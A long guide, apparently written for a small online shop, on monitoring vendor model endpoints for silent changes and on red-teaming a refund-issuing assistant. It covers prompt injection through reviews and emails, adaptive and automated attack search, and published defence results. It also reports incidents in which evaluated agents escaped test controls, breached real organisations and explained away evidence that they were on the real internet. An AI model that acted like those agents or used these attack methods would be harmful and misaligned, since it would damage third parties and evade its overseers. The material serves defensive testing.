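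They also draw on earlier work by Echterhoff and colleagues (2024) on "negative flips", tasks that an old version got right and a new one gets wrong even though the new version's average is higher. This can happen with attacks too. Suppose the shop replays 200 old attacks, of which 10 succeed against the old version and 6 against the new one. If the old version stopped 4 of those 6, the upgrade has fixed 8 weaknesses and introduced 4. An attacker needs only one, so the shop has to compare the versions attack by attack.

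An update may make attacks less likely to succeed, or more likely. The vendor may have trained the new version against attacks that worked on the old one. But a more capable model may understand an instruction in a rare language, or one buried deep in a long review, that the old one would have missed. Six of the nine vendors in Abraham and Bucknall's sample publish safety comparisons between versions, but these do not cover the shop's own setup, and fine-tuning can eliminate a safer version's advantage.

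### Comparing samples of output

The shop can plan this kind of comparison only if it knows the model has changed. To detect an unannounced change, it has to compare sets of answers rather than individual ones, because even an unchanged model's answers vary.

Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, turned this into a statistical test. The tester picks about 25 prompts, collects ten answers to each, and stores them as a reference. Later, the tester collects another ten answers to each prompt. A program scores the similarity of two answers to the same prompt by counting the positions at which they have the same token, and then computes

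D = (average similarity among old answers) + (average similarity among new answers) − 2 × (average similarity between old and new)

If the model has not changed, old answers resemble new ones as much as they resemble each other, and D is close to zero. For example, if two old answers agree on average at 12 of 50 positions, two new answers also agree at 12, and an old and a new answer agree at only 9, then D is 12 + 12 − 2 × 9 = 6. To check whether chance could explain a value this large, the program pools the answers to each prompt, relabels them "old" and "new" at random, and recomputes D, perhaps 1,000 times. If fewer than 5% of these shuffles give a value of 6 or more, it reports a change.

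In simulations, the test's median detection rate across alterations was 77.4%. The alterations included quantization, which stores the weights with fewer digits to save money, and watermarking, which adds a hidden statistical pattern to the text. When a model was fine-tuned with a single pass through 1,000 examples, the test detected the change more than half the time. Training on computer code altered how the model continued passages from Wikipedia, so a tester does not have to guess the subject of the new training data.

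Gao and colleagues then tested 31 commercial endpoints that offered Meta's Llama models in summer 2024. Eleven differed from the weights that Meta had published, and each audit cost less than a dollar. Each audit compared an endpoint with the published weights at one point in time, so the result doesn't show that the 11 endpoints changed during the study. If its vendor's model is closed, the shop has no published weights to compare with, so it needs a reference sample from the same endpoint, collected before the change it hopes to detect.

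Repeating the test also adds false alarms, more than one a day on average if it runs hourly with a 5% false alarm rate. *Behavioral Fingerprints for LLM Endpoint Stability and Identity* (Leshin, Shah and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that adds up the evidence from successive checks and reports a change only when the total passes a threshold. Each check takes 800 short requests. In controlled trials, the system detected changes to the model, version, serving software or quantization at the next check, but it needed 18 checks to detect a small change in temperature, from 0.7 to 0.6.

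### Tracking log probabilities

Before a model produces a token, it assigns a probability to every token it could produce. Some endpoints return the logarithms of the highest few, called log probabilities. These carry far more information than the answer alone. If the probability of "yes" falls from 70% to 68%, a tester who sees only the answers needs thousands of responses to notice, but one who can read the probabilities may need only a handful.

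The method of Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues is to send the single letter "x", ask for one token in reply, and record the log probabilities. The numbers wobble slightly even when nothing has changed, partly because the server processes other customers' requests in the same batch. So the program repeats the request, averages the values for each candidate token, and computes

S = (1/n) Σ |āᵢ − b̄ᵢ|

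where āᵢ and b̄ᵢ are the average log probabilities of token i before and after, and n is the number of tokens. It then shuffles the labels, as in Gao and colleagues' test, to see whether S is larger than chance would produce.

Chauvin and colleagues used this method to check 189 endpoints every hour for more than four months. They found 37 suspected changes, or 0.86 per endpoint per year, and 34 of them affected open models, whose users might have expected more stability. Nobody has confirmed these changes. The team asked four providers about earlier suspected changes. Two did not reply and two declined to give details, though one of the latter, Nebius AI, said it makes changes regularly.

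The main drawback is that only 23% of the endpoints they could reach through OpenRouter, which gives access to many vendors' models, returned log probabilities. LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that takes less compute, was also hard to detect with every method they tried. This matters because LoRA too can weaken a model's refusals.

### B3IT and inputs on the border

Black-Box Border Input Tracking (B3IT), a method from Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, comes close to the same sensitivity using only the tokens an endpoint returns. It relies on inputs for which two tokens are almost exactly tied as the model's first choice.

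A model gives each possible token a score, and the serving software converts the scores into probabilities. When only two tokens, A and B, are in contention, the probability of A is

P(A) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(a − b)/T))

where a and b are their scores and T is the temperature. Suppose the scores are tied, so that each token appears half the time, and then a small update raises a by 0.01. At a temperature of 1, the probability of A rises from 50% to about 50.2%, which is practically invisible. At a temperature of 0.001, the same update takes it from 50% to 99.995%, and B vanishes from the output. If A had started 2 points ahead, the tester would have seen A every time both before and after. Low temperature therefore hides small changes on ordinary inputs and magnifies them on tied ones, which the team call border inputs.

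Exact ties are common in practice, though in theory they should be extremely rare. They probably occur so often because computers round the scores to a limited number of digits and because of the same fluctuations that affect log probabilities.

The program finds border inputs by sending random one-token inputs three times each, at the lowest temperature the endpoint allows, and keeping any that produce more than one answer. An input perfectly balanced between two answers gives the same answer all three times with probability 1/4, so the search finds about three-quarters of such inputs. It needed fewer than 1,500 requests on most commercial endpoints.

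The program next sends each border input 50 times and stores the results. For each later check, it sends five border inputs three times each, measures how far the share of each token has moved, and averages this over the five inputs. It would be simpler to report a change whenever a token appears in one sample but not the other, but that would raise too many false alarms. With only three answers, a balanced input will show just one of its two tokens a quarter of the time by chance. All five inputs would do this together in only about one in 1,000 checks.

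The field trial had two parts, on different sets of endpoints. In the first, the team only searched for border inputs. It tested 131 endpoints serving 78 models and found at least one such input on 78% of the endpoints. The second part, which began earlier, monitored 53 endpoints once a day for 23 days and detected eight lasting changes. Together's redirection of the Mistral model was one of them, and two others may match another entry in the same changelog. The remaining five have no independent confirmation. For the first part, the team excluded endpoints with an average price above $0.50 per million tokens, so the trial provides little evidence about the most expensive models.

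Hourly monitoring would have cost an average of $0.52 per endpoint per year, and the initial search and sampling cost less than a cent. The table's costs are based on the higher prices of GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model. The accuracy column shows the chance that a method gives an altered model a higher change score than an unaltered one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect.

| Method | What the endpoint must return | Cost of hourly checks for a year | Accuracy |
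|---|---|---|---|
| Model Equality Testing | Answers of about 50 tokens | $146 | 0.67 |
| Log-probability tracking | Log probabilities for one token | $0.14 | 0.92 |
| B3IT | One token, at very low temperature | $2.20 | 0.90 |

The first two rows come from the log-probability study and the third from the B3IT study, which used more models and included subtler changes. The B3IT study also tested a low-temperature version of Model Equality Testing, which cost $67 a year and reached 0.88. Money is hardly an obstacle, so the shop's choice depends mostly on what its vendor's endpoint returns. B3IT fails on endpoints that hide the model's first reasoning tokens, and its border inputs are specific to one model, so the shop may have to search for new ones after each change.

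### From a detected change to a broken control

All these methods detect that the output has changed, but not whether a control has broken. In December 2025, Leshin and colleagues' monitor raised an alert about Parasail, a company that hosts open models, and Parasail confirmed that it had switched hardware suppliers after a machine failed. Another host, DeepInfra, triggered an alert at nearly every check of one model in November 2025. A team that reran its full set of attacks after each of those alerts would soon start ignoring them.

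What counts as a false alarm also depends on what the test is for. *AgentProv* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) is concerned only with whether an endpoint is running the model it advertises. When a host had added its own system prompt but kept the same model, Model Equality Testing wrongly reported a different model 67% of the time. The paper's alternative, which looks at which of several equivalent tools a model chooses, such as one of three calendar programs, cut that error to 7%. The shop may still prefer Model Equality Testing, because it would want to know about a new instruction from the vendor, and a few lines of prompt were enough to cause Grok's failures.

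Monitoring can also miss a change that matters. Suppose the vendor loosens a filter that acts only on hostile requests. Harmless prompts such as the letter "x" or a passage from Wikipedia would get the same replies as before, so every monitor described here could miss the shop's loss of a safeguard. The size of a detected change is also a weak guide to how much it matters. When Gao and colleagues compared hosts on a set of programming problems, the distance between the hosts' outputs accounted for only about 39% of the variation in how far their accuracy differed.

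To find out about a control, the shop has to send requests that exercise it. The usual tool is a regression set, a fixed collection of past attacks that the shop runs again after every change. *RADE* (2026), a framework for deciding when an AI system should answer, act or hand over to a person, offers a simple way to compare two such runs. It sorts every response into an outcome, such as answering, declining, escalating to a human or authorising an action, and calculates

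D = Pr[g_old(x) ≠ g_new(x)]

where g_old(x) and g_new(x) are the outcomes for request x before and after the change. If 12 of 400 requests end differently, D is 3%. That figure is not a verdict, because an update can change outcomes for the better. Perhaps nine refund requests that the assistant used to approve now go to a human, and three that it used to decline now end in a payment. The shop should start with those three.

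The measure misses changes in content that leave the outcome the same. An assistant that used to explain the returns policy, and now promises a refund the policy forbids, has "answered" both times, so *RADE* pairs the measure with a separate check of what the answers contain. D will rarely be exactly zero, even if the vendor has changed nothing, because some borderline requests end differently from one run to the next. The shop could estimate how many do by running the requests twice on the same day, before any change.

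## Preparing a safe test of the system that is actually running

Before the shop reruns old attacks or tries new ones, it has to decide which system to attack. The easiest target is a staging copy, a separate installation where developers try out changes before customers see them. A red team can do little damage there. But the staging copy differs from production, the system customers use, so a good result in one may not hold in the other.

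### How a copy can pass while production fails

If the red team sends 200 attacks to the shop's staging copy and none succeeds, the production system may still be vulnerable. The copy may have last month's system prompt. Its corpus may contain 500 sample documents and no customer reviews, in which case nobody has tested an attack through a review. Its refund tool probably uses a login that can't issue refunds, so the model gets an error message instead of the confirmation it would get in production.

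Some differences appear only under real traffic. To save money, the production system might send short questions to a smaller model that the red team has never attacked. It may also have a fallback, which takes over when the main component fails. For example, if the vendor's endpoint takes more than ten seconds to answer, the shop's software might send the request to another vendor's model, with a prompt that nobody has revised for a year. A quiet staging copy rarely times out, so the red team never tests the fallback, but an attacker might reach it on a busy evening. Engineers may also have switched off the input filter during a sale because it slowed replies, and forgotten to switch it back on. Reviewing the design document would miss all of this, since it describes the system the engineers intended to build.

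Configuration can greatly change test results. In a technical report quoted by CyberScoop, OpenAI found that its models' propensity to compromise infrastructure could drop more than a hundredfold with ChatGPT's production system prompt and harness, the software that connects a model to its tools. The figure is OpenAI's own and describes what can happen rather than the average. Production was safer in that case, but the shop's production system could easily be less safe than its staging copy, because the copy lacks the reviews and the working refund tool that an attacker would use.

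### Taking a snapshot of the live system

A configuration snapshot records every component version and setting in use when a test ran. The shop should take the snapshot from the running system by observing each component in operation.

The software can record the prompt by saving a complete request, including any fetched passages, just before it goes to the vendor. This would reveal a change like the one behind Grok's July failure. To record the model, the snapshot needs the model name the shop requested, the name the endpoint returned, the temperature, and the routing and fallback rules. It should also include a reference sample of the model's output.

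For the corpus, a program can compute each document's hash, a short string that almost certainly changes if the document changes at all. The hashes of 20,000 documents fit in under two megabytes. The snapshot should also list the search settings, such as the length of each passage and the number of passages the model receives.

An engineer should check the refund tool's permissions in the payment company's system, which shows everything the tool's login is allowed to do. The shop's code shows only what the tool does with that login. To check the input filter, the engineer can add a harmless phrase to its blocklist, send that phrase through the website, and see whether the filter stops it and the log records it. If the assistant runs on several servers, the engineer should repeat the checks on each, because one server may have missed an update.

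The next step is to compare the snapshot with the documentation. The shop's comparison might look like this:

| Part | Documentation | Snapshot | What the shop does |
|---|---|---|---|
| System prompt | Version 14 | Version 14, plus two sentences about Easter deliveries that the code adds | Tests the full text |
| Model | One pinned version | The pinned version, with an older model as a fallback | Attacks both models |
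| Refund tool's login | Can look up orders and pay refunds | Can also issue gift cards | Removes the extra permission |
| Corpus | Excludes the purchasing folder | Contains 212 purchasing files | Removes the files at once, since customers may already be able to reach them |
| Input filter | On | On, but passes any message that it can't check within two seconds | Includes a test under heavy traffic |

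The shop has learned all this without sending any attacks. Sometimes the live setting is right and the documentation needs correcting. If the shop repairs the live system, it needs a new snapshot before the test begins. It also needs a snapshot when the test ends, because staff and vendors may have changed the system during the test. If the before and after snapshots don't match, the team has to work out which configuration each attempt was run against, or repeat the attempts.

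A snapshot can't include the vendor's side of the endpoint. It would also show an attacker how the system is laid out, so it should list logins but not their passwords, and few people should be able to read it. The shop will probably have to design its own format. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026), a US government review that drew on three workshops and 87 papers, describes best practices and even common terminology in this field as nascent.

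### Claims that a test can refute

The shop's security policy might say that "refunds are protected". No test could show this to be false, because it doesn't say who the refunds are protected from or what would count as a failure. A testable version would be:

*A customer with an ordinary account, who can chat with the assistant and post reviews but has no staff login, can make the refund tool pay a refund that the returns policy forbids in no more than 1% of attempts. An attempt is one conversation of up to 20 messages.*

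This claim specifies the attacker, the access, the outcome and the tolerated rate. It also defines an attempt, since an attacker allowed 200 messages per conversation would probably do better than one allowed 20. A promise of a refund doesn't count as a success, because the outcome is a payment. If the red team gets 6 forbidden refunds in 200 attempts, that is evidence against the claim, because with a true rate of 1%, six or more successes would happen less than 2% of the time.

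The manager responsible for the losses should set the attack success rate the shop will tolerate. If fraudsters make 50 attempts a day and the tool pays at most £100 per successful attempt, a 1% success rate costs the shop up to £50 a day on average. If that is too much, rewording the prompt may not be enough, and the shop may need a person to approve some refunds.

Other controls need different wording.

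| Loose statement | Claim that a test can refute | Tolerated rate |
|---|---|---|
| "Refunds are capped" | Nobody who controls what the model writes can make the refund tool pay more than £100 on one order | Zero |
| "Customer data is private" | A customer with an ordinary account can't make the assistant reveal another customer's address or orders | Zero |
| "Supplier prices are confidential" | No passage from the purchasing folder reaches the model during a customer's conversation | Zero |
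| "Staff watch for abuse" | When the tool pays a forbidden refund, an alert reaches a member of staff within 15 minutes | At most one miss in ten |

To test the cap, the red team can bypass the model and send requests directly to the refund tool, including several small refunds on one order that total more than £100. The claim about supplier prices concerns what the model receives, so the team can check it in the search logs even if the assistant never repeats a price. When the tolerated rate is zero, one successful attack disproves the claim, but no number of failed attacks proves it. Zero is a realistic target for the cap because code enforces it. For customer data, zero is realistic only if code also keeps other customers' records from reaching the model.

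### Choosing attacks from public lists

Each claim leaves open which methods an attacker might use. Testers can find possible methods in MITRE ATLAS, the American non-profit MITRE's public catalogue of attacks on AI systems. Vectra AI's *MITRE ATLAS explained* describes ATLAS "tactics" as an attacker's goals at each stage and "techniques" as the methods for reaching them. ATLAS also contains case studies and defensive measures.

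The catalogue is growing quickly, so a test plan should name the edition it uses. MITRE ATLAS's *Updates* (2025) lists 15 tactics and 66 techniques for the September 2025 edition. Vectra AI, a security company, counts 16 tactics and 84 techniques in the November edition and mentions another update in February 2026. Since September 2025, ATLAS has labelled each technique by the strength of the evidence that it works. "Feasible", for example, means the technique has worked in a research or academic setting. A small organisation can use these labels to decide what to try first.

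OWASP, a non-profit that publishes guidance on software security, has a shorter list of ten risks for applications built on language models. The 2025 edition includes prompt injection, disclosure of sensitive information, excessive agency (giving a model more power to act than its job requires) and unbounded consumption (letting users run up the operator's costs). It has a separate list for agents, systems in which a model uses tools to carry out a task over many steps. The shop can use these lists to check whether it has forgotten a whole kind of risk. They are less useful as a test plan, because an entry such as "excessive agency" describes a design weakness without telling a tester what to do.

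The shop should start from its claims and use the lists to find routes to each forbidden outcome. For the refund claim, an ordinary customer could try direct prompt injection in the chat or indirect injection through a review. This test can leave out tampering with the vendor's training data, because a customer can't do that. Steps that many attacks depend on deserve extra attention. MITRE's Center for Threat-Informed Defense (2026) mapped attacks on OpenClaw, an open-source agent, to ATLAS and looked for such "chokepoint" techniques. In the shop, the refund tool is a chokepoint because every automatic refund has to pass through it, however the attack began.

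Ready-made tests may become easier to find. MITRE's Center for Threat-Informed Defense has written code that simulates prompt injection against organisations' chatbots. It plans to release the code publicly and connect it to Caldera, MITRE's software for automating simulated attacks. Testers would still need to adapt such code to the shop's refund rules.

The lists leave out whatever is particular to the shop. Neither includes a polite customer who asks for a refund on someone else's kettle, or a rule that photographs are required above £50. They also don't show how often a technique works against this assistant, and they miss attacks developed since the last edition. ATLAS concentrates on AI, so Thoughtworks (2026), a software consultancy, describes it as a complement to ATT&CK, MITRE's broader catalogue of attacks on computer systems. Thoughtworks finds that teams without a shared vocabulary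 often overlook risks or reduce them to a checkbox exercise. A team can also turn ATLAS into a checkbox exercise by trying each technique only once. The better safeguard is to have someone who knows the returns desk, and how customers already cheat it, add their own attacks.

### Staging, a mirrored copy or production

Once the shop has chosen its claims and techniques, it can decide where to attack. A staging copy suits attacks that might destroy data or overload a server. It also suits early trials of attacking programs that might do something unintended.

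A mirrored copy is a closer match. The shop builds it from the snapshot, with the same prompt, search settings, filters and model version, but connects it to a refund tool that can't pay. The red team can make thousands of attempts there without slowing down customers. The copy's main weaknesses are that it goes out of date as soon as someone changes production and that it can't safely contain real customers' records, so the shop has to use fake ones. The vendor may also treat the copy's account differently from the live one. The test also can't show whether the people who watch the real system would notice an attack, unless the shop sends them the copy's logs.

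Only production has the exact configuration that customers use and the staff who would have to respond to an attack, but it is also the only place where a mistake can affect a customer. It is therefore sensible to make most attempts on the mirrored copy and repeat a sample in production. For example, the shop might make 2,000 attempts on the copy and repeat 100 of them in production. The sample should include attacks that failed on the copy as well as those that worked, because the dangerous error is missing an attack that fails on the copy but succeeds in production. If the results differ more often than chance would explain, the copy is inaccurate, and the shop can't rely on the other 1,900 results.

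### How European banks test live systems

The Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), an EU law on the computer security of financial firms, is the basis for the European rules on attack tests at banks. It requires firms that authorities select to undergo threat-led penetration testing, in which the red team imitates the attackers the firm is most likely to face. The firms must do this at least every three years, though the authority can ask for more or less frequent tests (Advisera, *DORA Chapter 4 Article 26*). Regulation Tomorrow (2025) gives the same interval in its account of a guide that the European Central Bank issued for the largest banks in November 2025.

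Under the European Commission's regulation on these tests, a small "control team" inside the bank manages the test without the blue team's knowledge and chooses at least three attack scenarios. The active attack lasts at least 12 weeks. If the testers get stuck, the control team can give them a "leg-up", such as a login, so that they can test the later steps. The head of the control team can suspend the test if it threatens to damage data or interrupt important services.

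Within ten weeks of the end of the attack phase, the red and blue teams must replay what each did, and the control team must hold a joint purple-team exercise on the weaknesses they found. The blue team's report must list what it detected at each step of the attack and the log entries that show it.

The shop would do better to copy the procedure than the timetable. A shop that edits its prompt every week would make about 150 changes in three years. It could shorten the attack phase from 12 weeks to a few days and still keep the leg-up and the replay. For instance, if the red team can't get a hostile review past the moderators, an employee could place one in the corpus so the team can see how the assistant responds.

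### Evaluations that reached real organisations

A badly prepared test can harm outsiders, as AI developers found in 2026 when they tested their own models' ability to attack computers. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes a review of 141,006 test runs. In six of these runs, which made up three incidents, Claude models broke into real organisations' systems.

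The models were supposed to retrieve hidden text from an invented company's machines. The prompt said they were in a simulation without internet access. The machines were in fact online because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the partner that built the tests. One model attacked a real company that shared a name with the invented one and reached several hundred rows of its data. Another published a harmful software package, which 15 real systems ran. Checking the live network against the prompt would have revealed the mistake before any model started work.

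US Rep. Casar's office complained in a letter that the earliest of the three incidents, in April, went undetected for about three months, and that nothing suggests Anthropic's own systems would ever have caught them. In August, Anthropic found a fourth incident that its first search had missed. It dated from January, so it had gone undetected even longer than the April one.

Anthropic first described the incidents as closer to an operational failure than a model failure, with the models apparently treating everything they encountered as part of the exercise. It later concluded that the models tended to explain away evidence that they were on the real internet, and that they too readily risked harm to finish a task. Anthropic still believes that none of the incidents would have happened if the machines had been offline as intended.

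OpenAI's agents did more to get out. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) explains how agents under evaluation got round the controls meant to keep them off the internet, and in July broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI had several chances to stop them. A monitoring tool raised an alert on 27 June, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), but the staff on call let the evaluation continue. In early July, OpenAI repaired the internal service the agents had been misusing and resumed its cybersecurity evaluations. The agents were back on the internet by 8 July, but OpenAI did not begin stopping the runs until 19 July.

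Impossible tasks made the problem worse, because agents that couldn't find a permitted solution looked for one that wasn't permitted. The evaluation had 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved. Those 198 accounted for 93% of the tasks that the agents discussed among themselves.

Both companies have since tightened their tests. OpenAI says it is building more isolated test environments, restricting internet access and spending more on monitoring its models' reasoning. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) admits that the company had relied largely on one layer of defence, the configuration of the test environment. Anthropic now asks partners that test its models with reduced safeguards to verify the configuration before every evaluation and to confirm that each task has a solution. Prompts must state limits as instructions ("You should not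 access the internet"), not as descriptions that may turn out to be false. Anthropic has also built a monitor that blocks attempted escapes, ends the task and alerts a person.

When Anthropic ran its monitors on the incident records, the ones that block in real time worked reliably. Another kind, which reviews a model's reasoning afterwards, would have missed the harmful package, because the model's reasoning led the monitor to classify the environment as a simulation. An operator should therefore base the rule for stopping on what the attacking program does, such as which addresses it contacts, regardless of the reasons it gives.

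### Rules for the shop's live test

The shop's assistant is much less dangerous than a model built to break into computers, but it can spend money, and its red team may well use an AI agent to write and send attacks.

The red team should work through test accounts that it registers in the ordinary way, with invented names and orders. Rao and colleagues note that some models have been able to recognise tests, and a model that does so may behave differently, so the label "test" should be kept in a database that the model never reads. The records that the red team tries to steal should also be false, and each should contain a unique mark, such as a phone number that belongs to nobody. If that number appears in a reply to the wrong account, the shop has proof of a leak without having exposed a real person. Hostile reviews also need a mark, and the search program needs a rule that only test accounts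 can retrieve them, so that they don't affect replies to real customers.

For these accounts, the refund tool should run all the shop's own checks and then, instead of contacting the payment company, record the payment without making it. It should still return its usual confirmation so that the conversation continues normally. If the tool records the payment before checking the £100 limit, the test will count refunds that the limit would have stopped. This setup leaves the payment company's checks untested, but the shop can test those with a few £1 refunds to its own card.

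The computer that sends the attacks should be able to reach only the shop's website and, if it uses an AI model, that model's endpoint. Before the test, an engineer should try to reach another address from that computer and confirm that the connection fails. The shop can authorise attacks on its own systems but not on its suppliers', so it needs to check its contracts with the model vendor and the payment company and ask permission where necessary. A vendor that mistakes the test for real abuse might suspend the shop's account, which would cut off every customer.

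A spending cap limits the damage if an attacking program gets stuck in a loop. If each message costs 2p, then 200 attempts of up to 20 messages cost at most £80, and the shop might set the cap at £100. The shop should also limit the number of messages per minute so that the test doesn't delay replies to customers.

Staff should write the stop conditions before the test, when nobody has a reason to argue for continuing. The shop could stop if a real customer's data appears in a test conversation, the tool makes an unexpected payment, the attacking computer tries to contact a forbidden address, customers' waiting times double, or the logs stop recording. Software should enforce as many of these conditions as possible. For the rest, one named person needs the authority to stop the test without asking anyone, and should restart it only after finding the cause. OpenAI's experience in July suggests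 that fixing only the fault that staff noticed is not enough.

Few people should know about the test beforehand. In the shop, they might be the owner, the person with the power to stop the test, and a manager who handles payments. If the blue team notices the attack, it should respond as it would to a real one, but one of these three has to step in before it shuts down the assistant or calls the police, as the control team does in a bank. If the shop is too small to keep the test secret, the test record should list who knew.

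After the test, the red team removes its reviews, records and accounts, and someone rebuilds the search index and checks that the marked text is gone. The shop should also delete any notes the assistant saved from the test conversations and turn off the refund tool's recording mode. The closing snapshot should show no trace of the test. If a hostile review remains in the corpus after the rule hiding it from customers is gone, the test has introduced a real weakness into the system.

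## Testing whether the system can be exploited

The red team now has a close copy of the live system, a list of claims to refute and rules for stopping. Before it begins, it also needs a reliable way to tell whether an attack worked. It starts by replaying the attacks it already has, which takes the least effort. It then varies them, runs a program that searches for new ones, and gives people the cases the program can't solve.

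### A bad sentence and an exploit

The refund claim covers only refunds that are paid, so a promise of a refund doesn't count. A grader is the person, rule or model that decides whether an attempt succeeded. If it reads only the conversation, it could miss an improper payment followed by a polite reply about delivery times. It should read the refund tool's record and compare each payment with the returns policy.

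Google's researchers tested whether a hostile email or calendar invitation could make Gemini send a user's private data to an attacker. *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (Shi, Lin and colleagues, 2025) counted an attack as successful only if Gemini made a function call containing the data, not if it only wrote out the call as text. OpenAI's tests also include outcomes beyond bad text, such as fraudulent payment instructions, forwarded access keys and disabled two-factor login (The Hacker News, 2026).

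The tool's record also shows near misses. If the model requests a £300 refund and the cap rejects it, the attack has manipulated the model, but the shop has lost no money. The team should count these cases separately to see how often only the cap prevented a loss.

### Replaying known attacks

Each entry in the regression set should store everything needed to reproduce the attack, along with the forbidden outcome and the configuration in which the attack last worked. For example, an attack through a review works only with the right account, the review in the corpus and a question that retrieves it. The set also needs legitimate requests, such as a refund for a kettle that arrived broken. Otherwise an assistant that refuses every request would get a perfect score.

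A replay can run unattended and produces one result per attack, which the team compares with the previous run. Replaying a set of 200 attacks five times each, with an average of four messages per attempt at 2p a message, costs £80.

An attack can fail even though the assistant is no safer. For example, if the shop stops selling the kettle named in a hostile review, customers stop asking about it and the search program stops fetching the review. The team should count a failed attack as stopped only if the search log shows that the hostile text reached the model.

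### Why a fixed set misleads

A replay can't find an attack that isn't in the set, and this matters more as the shop makes repairs. Suppose 1,000 messages would produce an improper refund, and the set contains 50 of them. Engineers then block 45 of the 50. The success rate on the set falls from 100% to 10%, but as many as 955 of the 1,000 messages may still work. A good repair would also stop many messages outside the set, but replaying the set can't show whether it did.

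Shi and colleagues at Google tested Gemini 2.0 on 1,799 prompts containing attacks developed against it, and 92% succeeded. Google then trained Gemini 2.5 to resist attacks produced by the same methods, and the success rate on those prompts dropped to 18%. But when the team developed new attacks against Gemini 2.5 itself, the best one, hidden in a calendar invitation, worked in 94.6% of test conversations.

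The two figures cover different tools, so they are not directly comparable. Like-for-like tests show that the training did help: across three attack methods and two scenarios, the average attack success rate fell from about 89% on Gemini 2.0 to 42% on Gemini 2.5. The fixed set had correctly shown an improvement but greatly exaggerated its size.

*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) tested 12 published defences against adaptive attacks, which an attacker revises in response to the particular defence. The original evaluations of most of these defences found attack success rates near zero, but the adaptive attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of them.

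Several of the tests used AgentDojo, a benchmark in which an assistant does office tasks while an attacker plants instructions in the material it reads. The table compares AgentDojo's standard fixed-template attack with one by a program that could query the system up to 800 times per scenario. The last column gives the share of ordinary tasks the assistant completed with the defence in place.

| Model and defence | Standard attack | Adaptive search | Median queries to first success | Ordinary tasks completed |
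|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, no added defence | 30% | 100% | 13 | 74% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, markers separating trusted from untrusted text (Spotlighting) | 28% | 99% | 14 | 75% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, a second run to compare tool calls (MELON) | 0% | 89% | 20 | 58% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, an input filter (PIGuard) | 0% | 71% | 46 | 39% |
| GPT-5 Mini, no added defence | 0% | 75% | 58 | 72% |

Part of the gap arises because the standard attack got only one template, while the search got hundreds of queries. But real attackers can also try more than once, and the median search needed only a few dozen queries. PIGuard resisted attacks best on Gemini 2.5 Pro, but the assistant completed only about half as many ordinary tasks with PIGuard in place.

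An adaptive test can also identify a defence that works. Shi and colleagues added a warning after the untrusted text, telling the model not to reveal private information. With this warning, the calendar attack succeeded 10.8% of the time against Gemini 2.0 and 6.2% of the time against Gemini 2.5. One drawback is that users sometimes want an assistant to share their details with somebody they trust.

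### Varying old attacks

The easiest way to find attacks outside the set is to produce many variants of one that has worked. The red team might translate it into Polish, misspell it, spread it over five messages, move it from the chat to a review or attach it to an order for a toaster. Google automated this step by giving a model some successful attacks and instructing it to adapt them to new situations. Shi and colleagues report that this produced many thousands of varied attacks in about as many steps as other methods needed to produce a handful.

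At the shop's prices, trying 1,000 variants once each costs another £80. The results show whether a repair was too narrow. If the original attack now fails but 30 of its 100 closest variants work, the engineers have blocked one wording without fixing the weakness.

Old attacks remain useful when the shop switches to another company's model. *DecodingTrust-Agent Platform (DTap)* (2026), a system for attacking AI agents, developed indirect injections against GPT-5.1 and then tested them on other models. The injections succeeded 60.0% of the time against Gemini 3 Pro, compared with 40.4% against GPT-5.2 and 35.9% against GPT-5.4. The shop therefore can't assume that attacks developed on one company's model will be weaker on another's.

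Varying existing attacks misses attacks that work on a different principle. If every attack in the set involves a lie about a broken kettle, the variants will be more lies about broken goods, and they are unlikely to reveal that the refund tool's login can also issue gift cards.

### Searching with an automated attacker

An automated attacker is a program that repeatedly proposes attacks, runs them, grades the results and revises the attacks. In the shop, it starts with a goal, such as a refund on another customer's order, and a description of what an ordinary customer can do. A language model proposes eight messages or reviews. The program runs each on the mirrored copy, and a grader scores the results. The program then returns the most promising attempts to the language model, along with their scores and the assistant's replies, and the model writes eight more. The loop ends when an improper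 payment goes through or the budget runs out.

The grader has to give partial progress some credit. Nearly all early attempts fail, and if they all score zero, the program has no basis for choosing which ones to build on. Nasr and colleagues had a second model score each attempt from 1 to 10. For one of their methods, Shi and colleagues counted how many edits would turn Gemini's output into the function call the attacker wanted, so a call with the wrong data scored better than an unrelated answer. The shop might give 3 points if the assistant looks up the other customer's order, 6 if it requests a refund that the tool rejects, and 10 if the payment goes through.

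The program will exploit any flaw in the scoring, so these points should only steer the search, and the success rate should count only payments. In one of Nasr and colleagues' experiments, the attacker had to make a model produce a chosen phrase. The attacker learned to repeat a string many times, which raised its score but gave no meaningful evidence about the defence. The team checked by hand that the attacks they reported did not exploit the scoring.

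In the simplest version, the attacking model's weights stay fixed and it improves only by reading its past attempts. A stronger version uses reinforcement learning to adjust the weights, making the model more likely to produce the kinds of attack that scored well. *PISmith* (Yin, Geng and colleagues, 2026) trained an attacker this way using only the defended model's replies. Attacks succeeded so rarely that *PISmith* had to modify the training to keep the attacker exploring and to learn more from the few that worked. Leading defences remained vulnerable in tests on 13 benchmarks.

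OpenAI's Atlas browser has an agent that can click and type on a user's behalf, and OpenAI trained an attacker against it. OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) explains that the attacker can try an idea in a simulator before committing to it. The simulator returns the agent's reasoning and actions, which the attacker uses to revise the idea. This gives OpenAI's attacker an advantage over outsiders, who don't see the agent's reasoning.

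The attacks it found can lead the agent through tens or hundreds of steps. In one demonstration, a user asked the agent for an out-of-office reply, but a planted email made it send the user's resignation to the chief executive instead. Some of the strategies had not appeared in OpenAI's human testing or in outside reports. OpenAI used the attacks to train an updated agent but published no success rates, so outsiders can't tell how much safer the agent became.

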